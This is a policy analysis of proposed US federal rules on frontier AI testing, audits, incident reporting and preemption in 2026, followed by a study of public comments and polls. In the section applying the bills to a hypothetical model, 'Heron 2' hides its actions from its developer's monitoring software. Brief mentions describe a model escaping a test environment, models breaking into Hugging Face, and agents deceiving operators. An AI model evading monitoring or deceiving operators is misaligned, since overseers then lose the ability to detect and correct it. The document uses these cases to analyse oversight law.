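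An advantage of computing power is that developers can estimate it before training starts, but companies have to count it in the same way. The 2024 proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one could report a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26 and avoid the rule. CCIA and SIIA both recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

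Omaar objected that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small, efficient model may be more capable than a large one, and preferred thresholds based on performance. But nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, so a performance threshold could not trigger a notice before training. Lawmakers could use both kinds of threshold. A large training run would trigger a short notice, and later test results would determine whether the developer had further duties. Developers whose models crossed the performance threshold with little computing power would have the same duties.

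Another compromise is to make disclosure compulsory and leave testing voluntary, as the 2024 proposal did. This allows for the immaturity of the science, but it also gives companies a reason not to test. If Heron's developer suspects that Heron can help make a weapon, it can avoid an embarrassing report by not running the test. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by giving developers a list of risks and requiring them to say whether they tested for each one and, if not, why. Insiders would then be important because they know what a report leaves out. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked OSTP for whistleblower protections at frontier companies, Just Security reports.

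The government could also give companies a commercial reason to cooperate with testing. Google proposed that a developer work with its "home government" on narrow, rigorous tests for national security, and that other countries accept the results instead of repeating the tests. However, the developer's foreign customers would then rely on tests by a government that might want to help its own industry.

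Legal protection in exchange for an audit is a stronger incentive. Suppose Heron's developer has a 2 percent chance each year of paying $100 million in damages, an expected cost of $2 million a year. If a law halved the damages for audited companies, the developer would save an expected $1 million a year and would pay $500,000 for an annual audit. A safer competitor with a 0.5 percent chance would save only $250,000 and would not buy one. The offer would therefore attract the riskier companies, which most need an audit, but their victims would receive half as much compensation.

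The audit would have to prevent enough harm to justify that loss. Lawmakers could limit the protection to the risks the auditor examined, and withdraw it from any company that hid evidence. They would also have to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, because a clean report would be worth even more to a company than it is now.

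## The bills of 2026 that would make testing or audits compulsory

The bills that Congress discussed in 2026 would give AI companies another reward for accepting audits, because federal law would replace some state rules on advanced models. In return, developers would have to admit outside examiners, report serious incidents or let the government stop a dangerous model. The dispute is mainly about how much power the states should give up and how strict the federal duties should be.

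### One national rule in exchange for audits

OpenAI proposed a version of this exchange to OSTP in 2025, when it asked for exemption from state rules in return for joining a voluntary partnership. The company went further in June 2026 with a blueprint that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that a White House framework from March would stop states from regulating AI development, which the framework describes as "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

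A single federal rule would save companies little today because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar. Companies would benefit more from protection against future state laws. Heron's developer might accept a yearly audit in Illinois but worry that another state will require monthly audits. Preemption would remove that worry, but it would also prevent states from acting on dangers that Congress had overlooked.

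An earlier attempt to preempt state AI laws offered little in return and failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI reports that Representative Jay Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption before Lori Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

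### What California already requires

The state law most often mentioned in this debate is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

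Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit. California's SB 53 does not, though it makes a developer disclose what part outsiders played in assessing its models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the means to check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. If Congress overrode all three state laws, California would lose its reporting rules, and Illinois would also lose its audits.

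### The June draft

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its audit rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these developers would each have to publish a framework like California's, follow it, and hire an "independent verification organization" to check it.

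The federal testing center would license these organisations. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, one would examine whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The developer would have to show the auditor unredacted material but could set reasonable security conditions. The center could order an extra audit after a serious incident. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also protect employees who reported violations of federal AI law.

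In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The summary mentions no end date for the companies' duties. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the freeze would also cover a California law that makes developers summarise their training data.

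The line between development and use would be hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required a company to train its chatbot differently might not, even if both were meant to protect the same children.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced the draft's central part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. A "large" developer, which has taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would also need a published framework, a public registration and an independent audit every year. A "very large"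 developer, which has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies belong to this top tier.

The yearly audit would cover only whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed organisation would have to decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

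This standard could be quite lenient. Suppose Heron brings benefits worth $2 billion a year and the disaster an assessor fears would cost $50 billion. On a simple reading, Heron would pass as long as the yearly chance of disaster was below 4 percent, because the expected yearly loss would then be less than $2 billion. Few people would accept that level of risk from a power station. Assessors also cannot reliably distinguish a 4 percent chance from a 0.4 percent chance, so two competent organisations could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

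King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because it leaves the methods to assessors instead of fixing technical standards in law, and so can adapt as models change. The Commerce Department would approve each assessor's methods and could withdraw its licence if they became obsolete. An assessor could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. That gives assessors a strong reason to report problems. However, developers would still choose and pay their assessors, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

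The FRONTIER Act's most important addition would let the secretary of commerce restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

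No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This limit would probably have changed the dispute over the unexplained export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the bill, the secretary would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and what the company must do to have it lifted. Officials might still avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to the model.

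The effect on states would be narrower than in June but last longer. The bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes this restriction as permanent. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but all three predate the bill, so the meaning of "new" will matter to those states. California's law on training data would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

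The new office that would run all this looks weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the office's duties, which include licensing the assessors, reviewing incident reports, updating the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. The Canary Institute points out that the bill provides no money for the office, although the office could charge fees. The June draft, by contrast, would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing center. The office would have no power to demand documents, and the secretary could dismiss its head at will. The institute also objects that the July bill dropped the protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting an incident through the new official channel.

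### The other proposals

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have negotiated a bill that might go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on the talks. The bill would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

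The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz later said he would like a role for "independent judges". The choice matters because whoever ran the tests would supply the evidence the government would need to block a release.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in those talks and published a six-point framework on 7 October. It would have NIST set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones. Government and private testers would then evaluate the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said that government experts might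 test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, while a private tester might check whether agents deceive their operators. The framework depends on whether NIST can write standards that carry legal force, but the agency has so far avoided prescribing specific tests.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced on 25 June, would require much less. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. As with the 2024 reporting rule, incidents that the developer had not noticed would go unreported.

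*House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The article appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It may be about the FRONTIER Act itself, since the power it describes closely resembles that bill's emergency orders.

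Anthropic has written its own bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports the reaction. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the text weaker than the main bill before Congress, apparently the FRONTIER Act. The difference would matter most in an emergency, because under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

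The table compares the proposals. An empty cell means that the proposal, or published reporting on it, leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What is examined, by whom and how often | Who may block a release | Penalties | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | For audits, frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the developer's framework and the framework's quality, by a licensed organisation, every six months | No emergency power, but attorneys general can seek injunctions | Up to $1 million a day | Three-year freeze on laws about developing AI models | Not introduced as a whole; the FRONTIER Act replaced its central part |
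| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Compliance, by an independent auditor, every year; for the top tier, also the adequacy of safeguards, by a licensed organisation | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Ends state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Introduced; sponsor preparing a new version |
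| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Developers of the most capable models | Safety tests, by testers still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | | Overrides state AI laws | No bill text by mid-September; Thune still working on a bill in October |
| Cantwell framework | Frontier models, including open ones | Models, by government and private testers, continuously; compliance, by independent auditors | | Civil or criminal, still undecided | | Principles only |
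| AI Incident Reporting Act | Models chosen by the Commerce Department | No tests or audits; incident reports within seven days | Nobody | | | Introduced in June |
| Anthropic's bill | | Evaluators need no licence | The government, if it convinces a court | | Overrides some state laws | Leaked; Anthropic rewriting part of it |

### Heron under two of the bills

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act have the same sponsors but would treat a medium-sized developer quite differently. Suppose Heron's developer took in $900 million last year and $2 billion over the past three years. It spent $4 billion on AI development over those three years. In March it releases Heron 2, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

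Under the June draft, the company's revenue would require it to have an audit by a licensed auditor every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be "large" but not "very large", so it would need only the yearly audit. If the company's framework promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and the company used a poor test, the FRONTIER Act's auditor could truthfully report that it had kept its promise. The June draft's auditor would also have to decide whether the test was good enough.

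Neither bill would require the company to have Heron 2 audited before launch. The company would have to publish a report on the model's risks by launch day. If its last audit was in January, the next would come in July under the June draft and in the following January under the FRONTIER Act, so customers could use Heron 2 for months before any outsider had to examine how the company had tested it.

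On 1 May the company's engineers discover that Heron 2 has been hiding its actions from their monitoring software during ordinary work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft's definition of a critical incident does not include such deception, so the company might not have to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report it by 4 May if the behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Canary Institute gives the deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in the June draft.

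The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend Heron 2 after concluding that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas the June draft would provide no emergency power. A provisional order issued on 5 May could last until 19 June, and a final order could then last until 17 September. If the company defied the order for ten days, it could owe $100 million. Willful defiance could also lead to prison sentences of up to ten years, according to *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA.

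However, the secretary might not hear about Heron 2 in time. Only the licensed organisations would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and they would examine only the largest companies. The warning about Heron 2 would come from the developer's own report to the new Commerce office, which would not have to pass it on. Under the FRONTIER Act, this company would therefore be supervised less closely in an ordinary year than under the June draft, but could face much more severe measures in an emergency.

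### Reactions and written comments

Preemption drew most of the criticism in June. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported a revolt that included labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Its headline overstates the freeze, since general consumer laws would have stayed in force. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate.

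Some Republicans also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned whether the draft left states enough room to deal with other AI problems. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general had already opposed preemption by the FCC. In return for preemption, both versions would let attorneys general choose to receive companies' incident reports and help enforce the federal rules, but state legislatures could not strengthen those rules.

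*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, invited feedback from stakeholders, experts and the public before the bill's formal introduction. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress, so the sponsors did not have to open a docket or respond to comments, and the public has to rely on what commenters and sponsors choose to publish. Capitol Releases, which carries congressional press releases, attributes the narrower preemption and sharper rules on audits and reporting to seven weeks of feedback. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), also from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improving the bill.

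The Canary Institute published a list of the comments it was preparing on the July version. It wanted the bill to define "loss of control" so that a model's escape from a test environment would clearly count, and to specify what an incident report must contain. It asked the sponsors to restore the protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to lower the computing threshold, since the bill only allows increases. This request is sensible because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

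Its most important legal point is that the bill would still preempt state rules if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, for instance as a violation of free speech. Companies could then face neither state nor federal rules on these subjects. A sentence linking the preemption to the reporting duties would prevent this.

Americans for Responsible Innovation later proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The FRONTIER Act would make large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use, but a company could speed up its research enormously without believing it had created such a risk. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence on this subject, so officials would probably learn significantly more if the law required disclosure.

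### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action by September. On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Moran's bill has apparently not advanced either. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation that he had planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

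Both House bills will lapse on 3 January unless they pass first. Cantwell is likely to lead the Commerce Committee under the new Democratic majority. Companies may therefore have to accept more federal testing than the FRONTIER Act requires, and get less preemption in return. But President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes, so Democrats will probably still have to give the White House some of the preemption it wants.

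## Who comments, and what the comments changed

Comparing the June and July texts of the House AI bill shows what changed after its sponsors asked for feedback. Federal agencies seldom make changes this easy to trace. Their dockets are a good record of who asked for what, but they are easy to misread.

### Who wrote in

Private individuals write most comments on AI policy, and organisations write most of the detailed ones. The table covers three large consultations. The 2023 figures come from NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Aaronson and Moreno counted the comments in a second NTIA consultation, on models that anyone can download. The 2025 figures come from IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025).

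| Consultation | Comments | From individuals | From organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, AI accountability, 2023 | Over 1,440 | About 1,250 (87%) | About 175: 48% industry, 37% advocacy groups, 15% research bodies |
| NTIA, open-weight models, 2024 | 326 | 241 (74%) | 85: 46% companies and trade groups, 29% research bodies, 20% nonprofits, 5% other |
| OSTP, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | 9,313 (93%) | 755, of which IFP analysed 721 |

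In 2025, individuals and organisations mostly wrote about different things. IFP used AI to sort the submissions and found that about 95 percent of those from individuals were about copyright, often its effect on artists. Most were very short, and about 40 percent were anonymous or signed with an obvious pseudonym.

IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 organisations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 721 concerned security, and 605, or about 13 percent, concerned evidence of the risks that AI poses. This last group contains many of the requests relevant here, such as standard risk tests, incident reporting and money for the AI Safety Institute. Organisations asked NIST to act more often than any other office. Frontier developers tended to avoid risk evidence and write about infrastructure and deregulation instead. Anthropic, which sent a long letter on weapons tests, was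 the main exception.

IFP grouped tests by developers with tests by outside auditors, so its summary does not show how many organisations wanted compulsory audits. Views in the letters vary widely. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines 45 of them closely. IBM wanted voluntary impact assessments for high-risk systems instead of mandatory outside audits. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, wanted legally enforceable audits for bias.

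Carvão and colleagues also had a language model sort the whole docket. It put 16 submissions under "Big Tech", 249 under "Small Tech" and 9,318 under "civil society", and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. The "civil society" label is misleading because it covers every individual as well as trade associations and large non-technology companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and PepsiCo are in the same group as an illustrator worried about copyright.

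### Why a count of comments is not a poll

The docket is not a representative sample of American opinion, because the commenters chose themselves. Roughly one American adult in 28,000 wrote to OSTP, and nothing suggests that those who did were typical. Carvão and colleagues nonetheless called the docket "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". The White House (2025) made a weaker claim, that the volume of comments "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

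A small difference in who writes can make a popular policy look unpopular. Suppose a country has a million adults, and 600,000 of them want the government to test models like Heron before release. One supporter in 20,000 writes to the agency, for a total of 30 letters. Of the 400,000 opponents, 10,000 are customers of Heron's developer. The company emails them a draft letter, and one in 50 sends it. The other opponents write at the same rate as the supporters. The agency receives about 220 letters against testing and 30 in favour, so 88 percent of the letters oppose a policy that 60 percent of adults want.

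*DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on US rules, found many campaigns like this, though it cited earlier research suggesting that agencies can filter them out.

Organisations also distort the count, because a company can comment in its own name and again through each trade association it belongs to. Carvão and colleagues found that the associations tended to repeat the views of established technology companies. Carvão and colleagues also quote Johnson & Johnson, a health care company, and ServiceNow, a software company, asking in identical words for standards that are voluntary "rather than compulsory". The two may have worked from a common draft. But a tally can also undercount business, since Business Roundtable represents more than 200 large companies and its letter counts as one comment.

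The choices analysts make when summarising thousands of pages of comments can matter as much as the comments. IFP considered over 90 percent of the individual submissions non-substantive, so a reader of its analysis would conclude that the public had little to say. Carvão and colleagues, working from the same docket, discarded under 5 percent of all submissions, and their readers would conclude that more than 9,000 people had offered a serious opinion on AI policy.

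The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, based its review on "some 755" submissions from organisations and academics. Subtracting IFP's count of individuals from the total also leaves exactly 755, so the two analyses may use the same classification, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm it.

### What polls find

Pollsters choose whom they ask. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, whose members are invited at random. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) is weaker in this respect because its respondents volunteered for online panels, although the institute weighted the answers to match the electorate. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about publishing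 test results.

| Poll | When and whom | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | Support 59%, oppose 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same people | Should government review of the most advanced models before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
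| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Should AI companies have to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%, the government 48%, each company 37% |

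Individuals' comments to OSTP focused on copyright and rarely mentioned testing, yet polls show that most people favour testing when asked. These findings are compatible because commenters chose their own topics, while poll respondents answered questions they might never have considered before. A poll is therefore a better guide than a docket to how many people would accept a testing law, though a docket may better show who would campaign over one.

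Support depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranges from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions. The same people answered all eight, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the gap. The lowest figure followed a warning that testing might give the government too much influence over private companies, and the highest came when the only alternative was no regulation. Verasight's answers add up to 100 percent with no one recorded as unsure, whereas 13 to 18 percent of the institute's respondents typically were, so people without an opinion may have chosen "support" in Verasight's poll.

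The polls also offered different options. The institute asked people to choose between voluntary and required government review. Gallup's respondents could choose independent experts, who were far more popular than the government. Some of the 65 percent who wanted required federal review might have preferred an outside auditor if the institute had offered one.

Few respondents were probably following the details. In one question, the institute described White House officials as "considering an executive order" on a more formal review process, eight days after President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September in which 81 percent wanted safety to come before innovation. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay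 ahead of China, but the published results do not show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

These are still large majorities, and they cross party lines. In the institute's poll, 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to authorise the federal testing office. The polls support the claim that Americans want someone other than the developer to test powerful models, but they provide little evidence of who Americans think should do the testing, how long a review should last or what should happen when a model fails.

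### From request to outcome

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after comments closed. Under the plan, NIST and its testing center would publish guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems for their own purposes. NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would support research into measuring AI, and the center would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The center would also work with developers to lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, and would examine foreign models for security flaws and censorship.

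The IAPP compared the 28-page plan with the 755 submissions and found that the plan reflected three major themes: AI education and training, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The plan left out three other common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It also included ideas that few commenters had pressed for, such as action against "woke AI". The IAPP published no figures for individual themes and did not explain how it coded the letters, so its findings are an informed reading of them.

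Many organisations praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and wanted the government to keep or expand it. The White House then kept the framework but asked NIST to delete its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The next table follows six requests from the 2025 letters to December 2026.

| Request, and some who made it | July 2025 Action Plan | December 2026 | Result |
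|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the testing center (Anthropic, CAIDP, Center for Data Innovation) | Gives the center a long list of tasks | Open under its third name, with a $10 million budget | Adopted |
| Fund a science of evaluation (CSET) | Asks NIST, Energy and the National Science Foundation to support it | NIST has issued several drafts and a report on statistics; the center remains small | Adopted in part |
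| Test models for national security risks (Anthropic, Google, CNAS, CSET) | Puts the center in charge, with help from security agencies | Five developers have agreements with the center; a separate classified process covers cyber abilities | Adopted |
| Create a national incident database (Center for Data Innovation, CNAS, CSET) | Proposes a center for sharing AI security threats, but no public database | Officials are building a system for companies to warn the government | Adopted in part |
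| Make independent audits compulsory (Leadership Conference, for bias) | No such duty | Two developers admit assessors voluntarily; bills are pending | Ignored |
| Publish findings openly (CSET, for AI research in general) | Asks the center to publish reviews of Chinese models where appropriate | The center stopped publishing reviews in June 2026 | Reversed |

The requests that succeeded were for things the government could do itself, with existing staff and companies that were willing to take part. The request that the White House ignored would have imposed a duty on companies. It has since gained support in Congress, but the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and the break-ins of 2026 have influenced the debate there at least as much as the letters from 2025.

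### Did the comments cause any of this?

A match between a letter and a policy is weak evidence that the letter led to the policy. Organisations made 4,784 recommendations and the White House put more than 90 actions into the plan, so many recommendations would have matched an action even if officials had read none of the letters.

Commenters also adapt their requests to what they think officials want. By the time OSTP opened its docket, President Trump had declared that he wanted American "dominance" in AI, so companies presented their proposals as ways to beat China. In such cases the government's policy may have shaped the comments. A large company that writes a letter can usually also get a meeting, and if its request succeeds, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter or the meeting persuaded officials.

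The 2024 consultation on open-weight models shows how hard it is to tell whether comments influenced policy. Anonymous individuals strongly favoured open models, and in line with that view, NTIA advised in July against restricting them for the time being. Yet Aaronson and Moreno, who compared the consultation with similar ones in Australia and Colombia, concluded that none of the three governments seemed responsive to public comments.

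It is just as hard to tell when a letter has failed, because one that seems to change nothing may have stopped officials from doing something worse. Volume alone was not enough in 2025, when more than 9,000 people wrote to OSTP, nearly all of them about copyright, and the plan did not mention the subject.

Distinctive wording is somewhat better evidence that a comment influenced the plan. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked OSTP for an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", and the White House proposed a body with that name in the plan. But many industries, including banking and electricity, have had centers with almost the same name for years, so anyone familiar with cybersecurity could have thought of one for AI.

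A citation in a final document shows that somebody read the comment, but not that the comment had an effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments they were rejecting, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that the agencies wanted a record that would stand up in court.

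Changes between a draft and a final version are the most useful evidence of what comments changed, particularly if the agency explains them. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) appeared online as a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. The final version summarises the feedback and describes how the working group used it. It does not attribute comments to particular people or organisations, so readers can see what changed but not who persuaded the group.

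NIST could provide something similar at the federal level, because it often consults on full drafts. Outsiders will eventually be able to compare the January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on benchmarks, with the final text. If NIST makes repeated runs a basic requirement, the Princeton researchers' letter will be a plausible cause, since it asked for that and they posted it. For most other changes, readers will not know who asked, because NIST does not plan to publish the comments.

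### Does business get its way?

Findings differ on how much comments change federal rules and whether businesses have more influence than others. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that they did. Later work with more data, by the political scientist Susan Yackee and others, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Studies that used software to compare large sets of comments with final rules found weak links at best between commenters' requests and agencies' actions. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which favours anyone who can afford to produce them.

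Most of this research concerns binding rules. On AI testing, agencies have mainly issued requests for information, and they are free to ignore the responses. Business influence could be weaker in this process because all comments count for less, or stronger because officials can listen to whomever they like.

Tran and colleagues examined the evidence in comments on AI to test a theory called information capture, in which an industry gains control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at 10 agencies and kept 2,664 after removing form letters and most short submissions.

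In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than their members did, which suggests that companies describe their own business and leave the legal case to their associations. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work, and 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. A language model extracted the citations. It found about 90 percent of the citing sentences in a hand-checked sample, so its mistakes probably don't explain a twofold difference.

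The result is only partly reassuring, because citations show what commenters submit and don't measure what officials believe. The most valuable thing a frontier developer can tell an agency is often the result of an unpublished test on an unreleased model, which it can report without citing anything. For example, no university could have supplied or checked what Anthropic told OSTP about its own weapons-related tests.

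The comments left out of such studies may still have been useful. *DOCKET* found more expertise in comments on federal rules than scholars had often assumed, and it classed nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical. A language model assigned those labels too, but the figure is a reason for agencies to keep reading comments from individuals.

### Decisions without a docket

Many of the most important decisions on AI testing since 2025 involved no public consultation. They include the testing center's change of mission (which came while OSTP was still working on the plan), the halt to the center's published reviews, the export controls on Anthropic's models and the September 2026 accord.

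The August 2026 testing framework is the clearest case, because officials showed it to leading developers but not to the public. Smaller developers, hospitals that might want early access to a model, and researchers who know how long a good test takes had no chance to point out mistakes.

None of this necessarily broke the law, since the framework is officially voluntary. But it is odd that NIST asked for public comment on optional guidance for calculating and reporting benchmark scores, while officials decided privately which companies may see a dangerous model first. The government could have asked for public comment on the review's rules without revealing any test questions.
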